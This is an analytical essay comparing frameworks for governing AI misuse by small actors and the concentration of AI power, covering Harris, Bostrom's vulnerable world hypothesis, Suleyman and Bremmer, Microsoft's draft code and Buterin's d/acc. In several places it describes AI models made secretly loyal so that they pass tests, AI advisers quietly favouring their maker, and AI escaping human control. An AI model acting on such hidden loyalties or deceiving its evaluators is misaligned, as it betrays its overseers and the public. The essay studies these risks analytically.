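# Governing AI misuse by the many and concentrated AI power in the few: frameworks that address both

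## Two dangers, and why reducing one can increase the other

Small-actor misuse and power concentration are two dangers that researchers, companies and governments connect with advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Small-actor misuse is serious harm that individuals or small groups, such as criminals or terrorists, do with the help of AI. Power concentration means that a few people, companies or states gain power from AI that others can no longer check. The obvious way to reduce either danger tends to increase the other. Restricting public access to powerful AI leaves it under the control of whoever restricts it, while giving everyone access also gives it to people who want to do harm.

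Most of the dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, and many sell access over the internet while keeping the model on their own computers. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Laws that single out frontier models often identify them by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Diffusion is the spread of AI capability, and of control over it, to more people and organisations.

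*Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, by the academic researchers Asawa and Gonzalez, describes an argument that had split into two camps by June 2026. One camp wants tight control of frontier models because bad actors could use them. The other suspects that talk of safety, sincere or not, helps a few companies shut out competitors, and it looks to open-weight models as a counterweight. Asawa and Gonzalez think both worries are legitimate. Whether they are right depends on how each kind of harm would come about.

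### A biological attack by a few people

The most discussed form of misuse by small actors is the use of AI to make biological weapons. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, points out in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that mass killing takes both motive and ability, and that few people have both. Somebody able to build a pathogen has usually spent years on a doctorate and has a career to lose, while somebody who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the skill and discipline. Even Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 14 people with nerve gas in 1995, tried and failed to produce anthrax and Ebola, although it had a trained virologist. A model that guides a novice through weeks of laboratory work, catching mistakes as they happen, would give the missing ability to people who already have the motive. Amodei grants that most of them may never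 try, since the work is slow and could infect the attacker, but he writes that the motive "only has to materialize once".

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) help novices with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading LLMs without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. Four of the 77 people with LLMs finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. With so few finishers, the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and for 21 of the 22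 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the LLM group completed the step. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that an LLM multiplied the chance of success by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. By Amodei's account, Anthropic's own measurements from the same period suggested perhaps a doubling or tripling in several relevant areas. The tasks differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a doubling would fall within the trial's range and a tripling would be above it.

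On computer-based tasks, by contrast, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with the internet alone, across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Models have also improved since then. A September review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), cites evidence that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. The laboratory trial therefore offers some reassurance about 2025 but little about 2027. Several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release on an international expert assessment.

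### A coup that needs few people

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), defines misuse as harm that a user intends "against the intent of the developer". That definition is sensible for a company deciding what to block, but it leaves out harm that the developer intends, or that a government intends after taking control of the developer. A filter aimed at users does not constrain the people who operate it.

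*Extreme power concentration*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes several ways those people could take power. In the most concrete scenario, an automated military coup, a company with a large technical lead trains its models to be secretly loyal to one person or small group while passing every test and doing their jobs. Those models help build their successors and pass the loyalty on. Armed forces, hurrying to keep up with a rival country, put the successors in charge of weapons, and eventually that person or group orders a coup. Coups today often fail because too many soldiers and officials refuse to go along, but this one would not need their cooperation. Amodei similarly fears that drone armies would leave too few "fingers on the button".

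The coup scenario cannot be tested in a randomised trial. 80,000 Hours calls parts of its own account speculative, and concedes that even after seizing one government, a few people would still be far from making every important decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) proposes a fair test for such scenarios. Concentrated influence does not establish catastrophe by itself, so an account must explain how that influence becomes harmful and why the usual corrections fail. The coup scenario meets the second requirement better than most, because it identifies both the correction, human refusal, and what would remove it. It is much less clear whether a hidden loyalty could survive years of outside testing.

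Power could also become concentrated more slowly, without soldiers. 80,000 Hours argues that if AI companies came to supply most of a government's revenue, the government would lose its economic reason to care about citizens whose work no longer mattered. People who rely on AI advisers to follow events may also get advice that favours the companies that built those advisers. Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the most likely abuser, followed by democratic governments with strong AI, undemocratic states that host large data centres, and AI companies, his own included. He thinks we should probably worry substantially more about people misusing AI to seize power than about individuals using it to cause destruction.

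### Where the cures collide

Suppose a government wants to stop the biological attack. A company that runs a model on its own computers can reject customers, refuse requests and keep logs for investigators, which are controls that *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists for AI providers. A company that releases its model openly gives up most of these controls. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the same international assessment, notes that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace. There is therefore a real case for keeping dangerous capabilities in few hands, and 80,000 Hours accepts that the risk of catastrophic misuse would be much lower if only one actor had them.

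But a company that can refuse a terrorist can also refuse a competitor or a critic. Asawa and Gonzalez warn that tight restriction would turn a few companies into single points of failure for everything that others build on their models. A single point of failure is one body or system whose error, capture or theft would defeat the whole arrangement. If the government worries more about those companies and pushes them to publish their weights, it reduces their control of the market, but they can no longer refuse anyone access to those models.

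How sharp the conflict is in a given field depends largely on the offence-defence balance, meaning how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to defend. Amodei expects biology to favour the attacker for now, because a pathogen spreads by itself while detection, vaccination and treatment must be organised across whole populations. He is more hopeful about computer security, where AI-led attacks have already happened on a large scale, because he thinks defence could keep up with enough investment. In a field like that, restricting access can increase the harm from misuse that it is meant to reduce. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) warns of an "offensive overhang", in which well-funded attackers advance quickly while water utilities, schools and hospitals lack access. The paper examines one form of graduated access, which gives users different capabilities according to risk and need.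 The research literature calls a related approach structured access.

Some measures reduce one danger without increasing the other. Auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties, for example, makes a coup harder without giving criminals new capabilities. 80,000 Hours adds that the same audits would help guard against AI systems escaping human control, a third danger that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio discusses alongside these two.

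### Harris's two axes

Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, describes the dilemma as a graph in his April 2025 TED talk, *The Narrow Path* (Harris, 2025). Along the horizontal axis, AI's power spreads to individuals, businesses, scientists and developing countries. Harris calls this direction "Let It Rip" and expects it to end in chaos, with floods of deepfakes, soaring fraud, hackers in critical infrastructure and amateurs doing dangerous things with biology. Along the vertical axis, power gathers in states or very rich corporations. He calls this "Lock It Down" and thinks it would probably end in dystopia, with wealth and capability concentrated in a few hands and surveillance everywhere.

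Harris draws two axes where many people would draw one line with two ends. He makes little of this choice, but it matters because on a single line every step away from chaos is a step towards dystopia. With two axes, a society can have some of both. *The AI Roadmap*, a 2026 follow-up from his organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, describes roughly that situation, with power becoming more concentrated even as open sourcing spreads the technology. A society could also, in principle, have less of both, which Harris calls the narrow path. His rule for staying on it is to match power with responsibility at every level.

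In the talk, Harris proposes countering chaos with limits on manipulative AI companions for children and with product liability, so that developers answer in court for the harm their products do. He proposes countering dystopia with protection for whistleblowers inside AI companies and a worldwide campaign against pervasive surveillance. In *Why Tristan Harris Fears a “Race to Recklessness” in AI*, a DLD interview also from 2025, he compares AI developers to building developers, who take more care if they are liable when something goes wrong. He also wants far more money for what he calls societal defence, and says spending on AI's power exceeds spending on safety and defence by a thousand to one.

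These are reasonable steps, but they suit smaller harms than the two described above. Liability applies only after harm has occurred, and it requires a company with assets, functioning courts and harm that somebody can trace. No company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and a government that commandeers a model may exempt itself from liability. Whistleblower protection depends on insiders who know about wrongdoing and object to it, and an AI-enabled coup is dangerous because AI would replace many of those insiders. The measures probably work best early on, while companies still employ thousands of people and the damage is still small enough for courts to handle.

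Harris also leaves open who decides. On the podcast The Great Simplification in March 2026, the host, Nate Hagens, asked him whether the "us" who should choose a better path meant all humans, government leaders or AI leaders. Harris replied that "this is a democratic conversation that we should have" and then turned to what he hopes will survive. The *Roadmap* likewise calls for democratic institutions to have the power to make AI serve the public interest. Few people would disagree with that, but it doesn't help an official who must decide this week whether a particular security firm may use a model that finds software flaws. The official needs to know what evidence counts and who can overturn the decision.

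### An illustrative calculation

The number of people who have AI determines less about the risk of catastrophe than either camp supposes, as some invented numbers illustrate. Nobody knows the true values. The example assumes that "catastrophe" means the same scale of harm in every row and that users act independently of one another.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| One million users, each with a 1 in 10 million chance of causing catastrophe | 1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000 | 9.5% |
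| The same users, with defences that stop 90% of attempts | 1 − (1 − 0.00000001)^1,000,000 | about 1% |
| Three controllers, each with a 2% chance of abusing power, any of whom can act alone | 1 − 0.98^3 | 5.9% |
| The same three, independent of one another, when all must agree | 0.02^3 | 0.0008% |
| All must agree, but a common cause has a 1% chance of corrupting all three | 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02^3 | about 1% |

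Cutting the number of users from a million to 100,000 at random would lower the risk to about 1%, just as the defences do. In practice, though, somebody has to pick the 100,000, and that person then has power over the other 900,000. Vaccines, air filters and repaired software involve much less choosing, but defences have weaknesses too. If one user finds a way round them and posts it online, the 90% figure no longer holds for anybody and the risk climbs back towards 9.5%. Even if the defences hold, a risk of 1% a year adds up to about 9.5% over ten years.

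A single controller would carry a risk of 2%. With three controllers, the risk nearly triples if each can act alone, but falls by a factor of 2,500 if all three must consent. Requiring the consent of several independent parties for an action is called joint authorisation. Its drawback, which the table leaves out, is that any party can also block a useful action, such as a fast response to an attack.

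Nearly all the benefit depends on the controllers being independent. A 1% chance of common corruption is 1,250 times larger than the chance that three honest-looking controllers go bad separately, and a fourth or fifth signature would barely change the total risk. A fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours shows what a common cause might look like. A US council of officials and company executives oversees all the country's AI development. The leading company holds only three of the nine seats, but it shapes what all nine members see because it also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. Those advisers quietly favour the company.

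So defences and independent checks can matter as much as the number of people who hold the technology, and a proposal that changes only that number omits some of the most effective measures.

### Access is not the same as power

The table also doesn't distinguish between having access to AI and having the means to use it at scale. Somebody who downloads an open-weight model can run a copy or two on hardware they can afford, while a company with its own data centres can run millions of copies as a workforce and use them to build the next model. Turning access into power takes computing capacity, the money to buy it and the legal authority to direct it all.

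Asawa and Gonzalez apply this to the hope that open weights will spread power. Building a model that matches the best takes data, talent, infrastructure and computing power on a scale that few can reach, and investors have little reason to fund a model that must be given away. Asawa and Gonzalez say that weaker open models would be safer but would not reduce the consolidation of power.

Legal authority can matter more than possessing a model. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reports that Anthropic pledged to give more companies access to Mythos, its model for finding security flaws, and that the US government opposed the idea. The government did not have to build its own model to have a say in who used Mythos. Amodei argues that companies have the models and data centres but lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what an AI autocracy requires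 would be illegal for them, or at least very suspicious. A state without a frontier developer could seize the data centres on its soil and run existing models at scale, but that would not enable it to build better ones.

One copy of a capable model may be enough to coach an attacker, who needs instruction far more than computing, but it does almost nothing to counterbalance a company that runs millions of copies. Publishing a model's weights can therefore create much of the misuse risk of full diffusion while delivering a modest share of the benefit. Open models do give customers an alternative and let outside researchers inspect them, but anyone who defends open release as a check on power also needs a plan for computing and money. Closing access has a similar gap, because it immediately takes capability away from the public and leaves the computing, money and authority with those who already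 had them.

### Four questions for any framework

Proposals in this field range from treaties to software, and they rarely describe themselves in the same terms. Four questions make them comparable.

1. Which danger does the proposal reduce, and by what steps? A filter on biology questions and a rule about who may command drones both go by the name of AI safety, and they have almost no machinery in common.

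2. What does it cost on the other side? Watching users closely enough to catch a would-be poisoner creates the records that a repressive government would want. Amodei, who favours strong safeguards against bioterrorism, warns that an overreaction to it could lead to "an autocratic surveillance state".

3. Whom must it trust? Oversight moves trust around more often than it removes the need for it. 80,000 Hours points out that stronger government supervision of AI companies could make a seizure of power by a company harder and one by officials easier. Outside evaluators might seem to solve this, but Asawa and Gonzalez observe that the companies still decide which evaluators get in, when, and how much the public learns.

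4. What must be true for it to work? Rules about access fail if users can turn to a less scrupulous supplier, perhaps in a hostile country. Voluntary safeguards last only while companies keep paying for them. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons cost close to 5% of the expense of running some of its models, and Amodei worries that competitors will save the money.

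## Bostrom and Suleyman: stronger states and global controls

Governments could make companies' voluntary safeguards compulsory, but that would not stop citizens who evade the rules or foreign governments that ignore them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that closing those gaps might take worldwide surveillance and something close to world government. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs AI at Microsoft, wants a milder arrangement that would still limit dangerous technology everywhere.

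### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has so far avoided drawing one through luck rather than careful policy. Once a technology has been invented, it cannot be uninvented.

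His main example is a history in which nuclear weapons turn out to be easy to make. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that a battery, a piece of metal and some glass were enough. Szilard could not persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. If the government closed the physics departments, some of the expelled students would guess the reason. Police could confiscate batteries and glass, but people would hide some. In this scenario, which Bostrom calls the optimistic version, extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious would destroy many cities, while the authorities raided homes and shot people for possessing banned materials.

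Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three parts. States cannot police their territory well enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to do things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many want money, power or status, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great personal sacrifice.

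Bostrom regards whether the hypothesis is true as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Why policing alone would not be enough

Easy bombs are only one way for a world to be vulnerable. The paper covers four, and they call for different remedies.

| Type | How the danger arises | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few people with extreme motives can cause it | Easy nuclear weapons | Preventive policing, with global governance if some states refuse to police |
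| 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | Weapons that reward whoever strikes first | Global governance |
| 2b | Very many people each gain from doing slight damage | A much worse form of global warming | Global governance, with closer policing if the damage is hard to observe |
| 0 | A technology that seems worth using has a hidden catastrophic effect | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Greater caution, if everyone who follows is careful too |

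Small-actor misuse belongs to the first row. A weapon that destroys one city must be very easy to make before it threatens civilisation, because hundreds of people would have to use it. A pathogen that could kill billions would be a threat on that scale even if five semi-skilled people needed a year to make it. Threats of punishment do not deter somebody who is willing to die. Secrecy fails once other people rediscover the method, and controls on materials fail if the ingredients are widely available. Bostrom argues that the remaining option is to watch people closely enough to catch anyone who starts preparing an attack.

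Bostrom doubts that reducing the number of would-be attackers would help much. Halving it might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a new weapon would need one attacker or thousands to devastate civilisation. Suppose, for example, that one person in a million would use such a weapon, or about 8,000 people worldwide, and that the number of attackers needed is equally likely to be between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, between 100 and 1,000, and so on. The risk then grows with the logarithm of the number of willing attackers. Halving that number lowers the risk by log 2 ÷ log 8,000, or about 8%, and a tenfold cut lowers it by only about a quarter. Restricting access works far better when would-be attackers are so rare that there may be none among the people who keep access.

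A government with perfect control of its own citizens can still strike its neighbours first, and Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were very good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. Only an authority that can bind states would solve this problem reliably. The same authority might be necessary against pandemic weapons, since one country without adequate monitoring would endanger all the others. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if it refuses to monitor its citizens because its constitution protects privacy.

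### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what intensive policing might involve, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, the police or a drone. People may take off the tag only where other sensors cover them. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of the other ways such a system could be used.

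As safeguards, software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and name badges until they are needed for an investigation, while AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. In one variation, a hundred randomly chosen citizens see the anonymised footage, and the authorities receive it only if at least ten of the citizens think it deserves a closer look. In another, only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear the surveillance tags.

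Bostrom argues that if monitoring one person came to cost about US$140 a year, monitoring everybody would take less than 1% of world GDP. For eight billion people, the total would be about $1.1 trillion a year. He does not forecast that the cost will reach this level, but he thinks that at that price the system could plausibly pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

### How far Bostrom endorses it

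Bostrom does not recommend building the panopticon, and he offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of arguments for and against stronger surveillance and global governance. He argues that the hypothesis gives a reason for them, which other reasons may outweigh, and that this reason is strong roughly in proportion to how likely the hypothesis is to be true. He suggests that it might be prudent to start with narrower measures, such as tracking key laboratory equipment and checking the backgrounds of staff in some laboratories. A few closely monitored companies could also make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a synthesis machine. He warns that such measures cover only some of the dangers, and perhaps only for a while.

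Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everybody. He also acknowledges that a captured world government might never permit the experiments that would reveal a better system. He says almost nothing more about such drawbacks, partly because he considers them well known.

If a popular blogger posted instructions for mass destruction, governments might have hours or days to react, while a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. Bostrom therefore considers building one in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to switch it on.

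He suggests that engineers could reduce that risk by building in joint authorisation and showing each official only the information they legitimately need, though he leaves open how likely this is to work. He adds that a careful project started in calm times might forestall a worse one started in a panic. Even if the project did increase the risk of totalitarianism, he writes, the protection might be worth that risk.

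These replies have some force, but his definition of devastation biases the comparison. He measures it in deaths and lost output, so a rich, orderly and permanent tyranny would not count. He mentions but sets aside a stricter version of the hypothesis that would include a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Tyranny therefore appears mostly as a side effect of the remedy, although AI could produce it directly. The exception is a footnote on rulers who no longer need their people because they have AI police and robot workers. He thinks such rulers would often have less reason to kill their subjects, since they would be secure and wealthy.

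Bostrom also counts institutional designs and organisational techniques as technologies in the urn. By that definition, a worldwide surveillance system could itself be a black ball.

### Would the weapon and the monitor be as he supposes?

The case for mass surveillance depends on the existence of a technology that is cheap to use, enormously destructive and hard to defend against. AI-assisted biology is the most plausible candidate, although the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues did not settle how much AI helps novices. Cyberattacks are already cheap, but they do much less damage, and engineers can repair software.

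Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom's argument, doubts that technology is moving towards easy mass destruction and warns against relying too heavily on governance. One black ball would still be enough for disaster, but his doubt weakens the case for building a permanent apparatus now. Bostrom himself weakens it further by noting that a period of vulnerability ends once people can afford protection good enough to keep the damage tolerable. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, builds his reply to Bostrom on such protective technologies. Better vaccines and air filters could make the cameras unnecessary. Even then, the people who control the cameras might not agree to switch them off.

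The monitor would also have to be extremely accurate. Suppose again that 8,000 of the world's eight billion people are plotting, and that the software wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand each year. It would flag eight million innocent people, or a thousand for every plotter. Bostrom imagines that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for each real plotter, which in this example would still mean 800,000 innocent people.

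Missed attacks are a worse problem, because they make surveillance least dependable against the kind of pathogen that most justifies it. If one success could kill billions, a 99% chance of stopping all 8,000 independent attempts would require a failure rate of about one in 800,000, which no police force comes near. Against a weapon that destroys a single city, surveillance that stopped nine attempts in ten would still save an enormous number of lives.

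Accurate monitoring does not help if the monitor is dishonest. The panopticon depends partly on AI to supervise its officers, and whoever supplies that AI could give it the kind of hidden loyalty that 80,000 Hours describes. Citizens would have trouble organising against a corrupt monitor because the cameras would record everything they typed, even in encrypted messages. Even if the chance of the wrong people capturing the system were only 1% a year, it would reach 63% over a century. Joint authorisation would reduce that chance but would slow action in the emergency that the system exists to stop.

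### Suleyman's containment

Suleyman fears the same two outcomes as Bostrom but wants many partial controls rather than a single, nearly perfect one. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar, he uses "containment" to mean the ability to monitor, limit, control and if necessary shut down a technology at any stage, from research to everyday use. He admits that societies have rarely met this standard. Useful technologies nearly always spread, driven by profit, national rivalry and scientific curiosity, though nuclear weapons are a partial exception.

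His dilemma is much like Harris's, with catastrophe on one side and a surveillance dystopia on the other. Giving up AI and synthetic biology would not be safe either, in his view, because societies need them to keep living standards from falling. His ten steps start with the technology itself and work outwards:

1. Fund technical safety research on a much larger scale.
2. Audit powerful systems, so that outsiders know what they can do.
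3. Use choke points in the supply chain, such as advanced chips, to buy time.
4. Bring critics into the work of building the technology.
5. Give companies structures that combine profit with a public purpose.
6. Rebuild governments' technical expertise so that they can regulate competently.
7. Negotiate international treaties.
8. Create a culture in which developers admit failures and learn from them.
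9. Build popular movements that demand change.
10. Make all these measures work together.

Suleyman calls the route between catastrophe and dystopia a narrow path, a phrase that Harris also uses, and he thinks societies will have to keep to it indefinitely. His plan has an advantage over the panopticon because no single step has to be perfect. An audit may catch what a company missed, and a shortage of chips may give auditors time to work. But some of the steps conflict. Chip controls slow down careless developers but also protect whoever already has chips. Strict regulation makes release safer, but the largest companies can afford it most easily. The tenth step, coherence, is a sensible aim, but regulators also need a rule for choosing between safety and competition when the two conflict.

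### The AI Power Paradox

Suleyman and Bremmer (2023), in *The AI power paradox*, come closer to an institutional design. Ian Bremmer is a political scientist who studies global risk. They argue that AI creates problems for governments and develops so fast that those problems become harder to solve. They add that AI is moving power from states to the companies that build it.

They propose five principles. Governance should be precautionary, with developers having to prove that their systems are reasonably safe, and agile enough to change as AI does. It should be inclusive, bringing in companies, scientists, trade unions and civil society as well as states. It should be "impermeable", covering every country and the whole supply chain from chips to users, because one dangerous model could do enormous damage wherever it came from. And it should be targeted, with different tools for different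 risks and regulators who can examine important models directly.

The two authors would build at least three international regimes on these principles. A scientific body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change would give governments an agreed account of AI and its risks. An arrangement centred on the United States and China would try to prevent an arms race and slow the spread of dangerous systems, perhaps with a third party monitoring advanced chips and data centres. A Geotechnology Stability Board would respond to crises. Its model is the Financial Stability Board, in which central banks, finance ministries and regulators from many countries look for weaknesses in the financial system and coordinate their responses.

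Only the scientific body seems to pose little risk of concentrating power. A deal between the two leading AI states to slow the spread of powerful systems could reduce misuse but leave everyone else dependent on those states. Suleyman and Bremmer recognise this dependence, writing that most countries cannot compete for AI leadership and will get access through a few rich companies and states.

They are equally concerned about the spread of AI. Within three years of the release of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, open-source teams had matched its performance with models less than a sixtieth of its size. Meta's first Llama model leaked onto the internet within days of its debut. The authors expected open-source versions to trail the leading models by two or three years, but that gap has since shrunk to months. They conclude that "some level of online censorship will be necessary",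 and would give the stability board authority to take down an extremely dangerous model or direct national authorities to do so.

This is the weakest part of the design because, as Suleyman and Bremmer themselves say, governments can do little to stop models from proliferating once they have been trained. Removing a model from a website does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. To find those, officials would have to search private computers, a step towards surveillance like that of Bostrom's cameras. Containment can probably stay moderate only if it works before release, through testing and control of computing power. The Financial Stability Board is also a poor template for takedowns, because it coordinates national authorities but cannot compel them.

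A handful of firms outside China decide what AI can do and who may use it, so Suleyman and Bremmer want those firms to attend summits and sign agreements. In return, the firms would have to follow the rules. States would keep a final veto and would have to guard against regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to serve themselves. The board would deal with the largest developers directly, as financial regulators do with the largest banks.

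The bargain reflects who actually has the knowledge, but it is less clear how regulators would avoid capture when, as the authors say, the companies alone understand most of what they are building. Giving every state a veto would also create the loopholes that the authors say the system must avoid, while giving one only to the strongest states would require the rest of the world to trust them.

### Trusting the centre in an emergency

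A weakness of both proposals is that they give central authorities the most power in a crisis, when outsiders have the least time and information to check them. A government that activates universal surveillance to stop a new weapon may be unable to explain the threat without revealing how to make the weapon. A board that orders the removal of a model may have to keep its evidence secret for the same reason. In both cases, the public could not easily tell honest officials from dishonest ones, because they would give much the same account.

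Bostrom could answer that his argument supports only a narrow power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. But the cameras would also record everything else, and only rules would stop officials from looking at it. His argument does not even require the global authority to be legitimate. He writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would "theoretically be satisfactory" for one dominant superpower to impose a solution on everyone else in a dire emergency. He presents this as following from a single consideration, and it shows how much that consideration leaves out.

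Suleyman and Bremmer offer a more political reply. They would spread participation widely, give regulators direct access to models and leave final authority with states. This addresses the power of companies better than the power of states, because it does little for citizens who are threatened by their own government. The writers Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine try to fill that gap by spreading AI and strengthening democracy.

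### Microsoft's draft code

Suleyman now faces these questions from inside one of the companies he wanted to contain. He leads the Microsoft team working on what Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes as very advanced AI that stays within limits and keeps humanity in control. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft released a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its in-house models for public consultation. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the draft is 37 pages long and that its core message is that people matter more than AI. Suleyman called it a constitution of sorts for future models in an interview with Reuters (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

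"Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control" (THE Journal, September 2026) reported that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans a revised version to guide development from 2027.

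These rules limit what a model may do against the wishes of the people in charge of it, but they do not limit those people. A model that always accepts shutdown is less likely to escape control, but it will also shut down when an executive or official orders it to for bad reasons. Obedience rules could even aid the kind of automated coup that 80,000 Hours describes, unless other rules required the model to refuse unlawful orders.

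Comparing the code to a constitution therefore overstates the resemblance. A political constitution binds the people who govern, and independent courts can enforce it against them. Microsoft writes this code, trains its models to follow it and decides how to revise it. Members of the public can comment during the consultation, but a rule about shutting down a model gives courts and regulators no new power over the company. In 2023 Suleyman was running another AI company, Inflection, which had just joined six others in a voluntary safety pledge. He and Bremmer welcomed such pledges but called them "no substitute for legally binding national and international regulation". Microsoft's code is no substitute for such regulation either.

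## Buterin: defensive technology and dispersed power

Universal surveillance, an international stability board and a company's code of conduct all depend on the people who run them. The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin looks for protection that would still work if those people were dishonest or wrong. He calls his programme d/acc, short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. "Differential" means developing some technologies faster than others, and Buterin would favour those that protect people, especially those that individuals and small communities can use without anyone's permission.

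### Origins in 2023

*My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) replied to a manifesto for faster technological progress that the investor Marc Andreessen had just published. Buterin agreed that technology has done enormous good and that even a decade's delay would do great harm, but he thought the direction of progress mattered as well as its speed. Days before the essay appeared, OpenAI's board had tried and failed to dismiss the company's chief executive, acting on information it would not share. Buterin complained that too many plans to save the world give a few people "extreme and opaque power" in the hope that they will use it wisely.

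Buterin also ran nine polls across three social platforms. He asked whether people would rather see one body get highly advanced AI ten years before everyone else or see everyone wait ten years. Each platform had separate polls for a company, a government and a multinational organisation. A majority chose the delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven. The polls were small and people who follow a cryptocurrency founder are not typical of the public, but these respondents distrusted a monopoly by any of the three.

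Buterin doubted that competition alone would keep power dispersed. Ethereum's community had worked for years to stop any one program from running most of the network, and he credited that work with reducing the share of the leading program, Prysm, from above 70% to under 45%. He expected superintelligent AI to be much harder to keep in balance, since the strongest system might improve itself and widen its lead over the others.

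### Why easy defence favours freedom

The central argument of *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) concerns the offence-defence balance. A small community that can easily defend itself can refuse the demands of a stronger neighbour, and it has less reason to watch or punish people before they do anything wrong. If attack is easy, everybody lives with the risk of catastrophe, and eventually somebody offers protection in exchange for obedience. Buterin expects such a world to pass through a war of all against all and settle into "rule by the strongest".

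Buterin's historical examples are mostly about terrain. Mountains helped the Swiss stay independent and helped the peoples of Zomia, a highland region of South-East Asia, live outside state control. The open Eurasian steppe made independence harder to keep. Technology can provide some of the protection that mountains did. If computers are secure, police have less reason to read private messages in search of hackers, and if vaccines arrive quickly, governments have less reason to confine people to their homes.

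Castles made defence easy and led to feudalism, and Buterin himself mentions them as the kind of defence he does not want. A castle protected the lord from his peasants as well as from his rivals, and good missile defences similarly protect a modern dictator from foreign armies. Buterin's argument for defensive technology therefore works only if ordinary people hold the defences, which makes the "decentralised" in d/acc as important as the "defensive".

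### What happens without each part

Buterin tests the programme by removing one part at a time. Without the defensive part, it becomes the fast, decentralised development that many enthusiasts for open AI favour. This may prevent a dictatorship by whichever group they fear most, but if attack stays easier than defence, a catastrophe could still happen or someone could still appoint themselves protector. It also does nothing to stop AI systems from displacing humans altogether.

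Without decentralisation, a central authority provides the defence. Buterin cites Bostrom's panopticon as the extreme case, and objects that the danger often comes from the central authority itself. He gives Covid as an example. He thinks virus research funded by several governments may have caused the pandemic, though this origin remains disputed, and he blames the World Health Organization for taking years to acknowledge that the virus spread through the air.

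Without acceleration, societies try to be safe by slowing technology down. Buterin accepts that this sometimes works, as with nuclear non-proliferation. But he thinks it cannot work forever, because delay means giving up a lot and whoever cheats most successfully gets ahead.

### The debate with Guillaume Verdon

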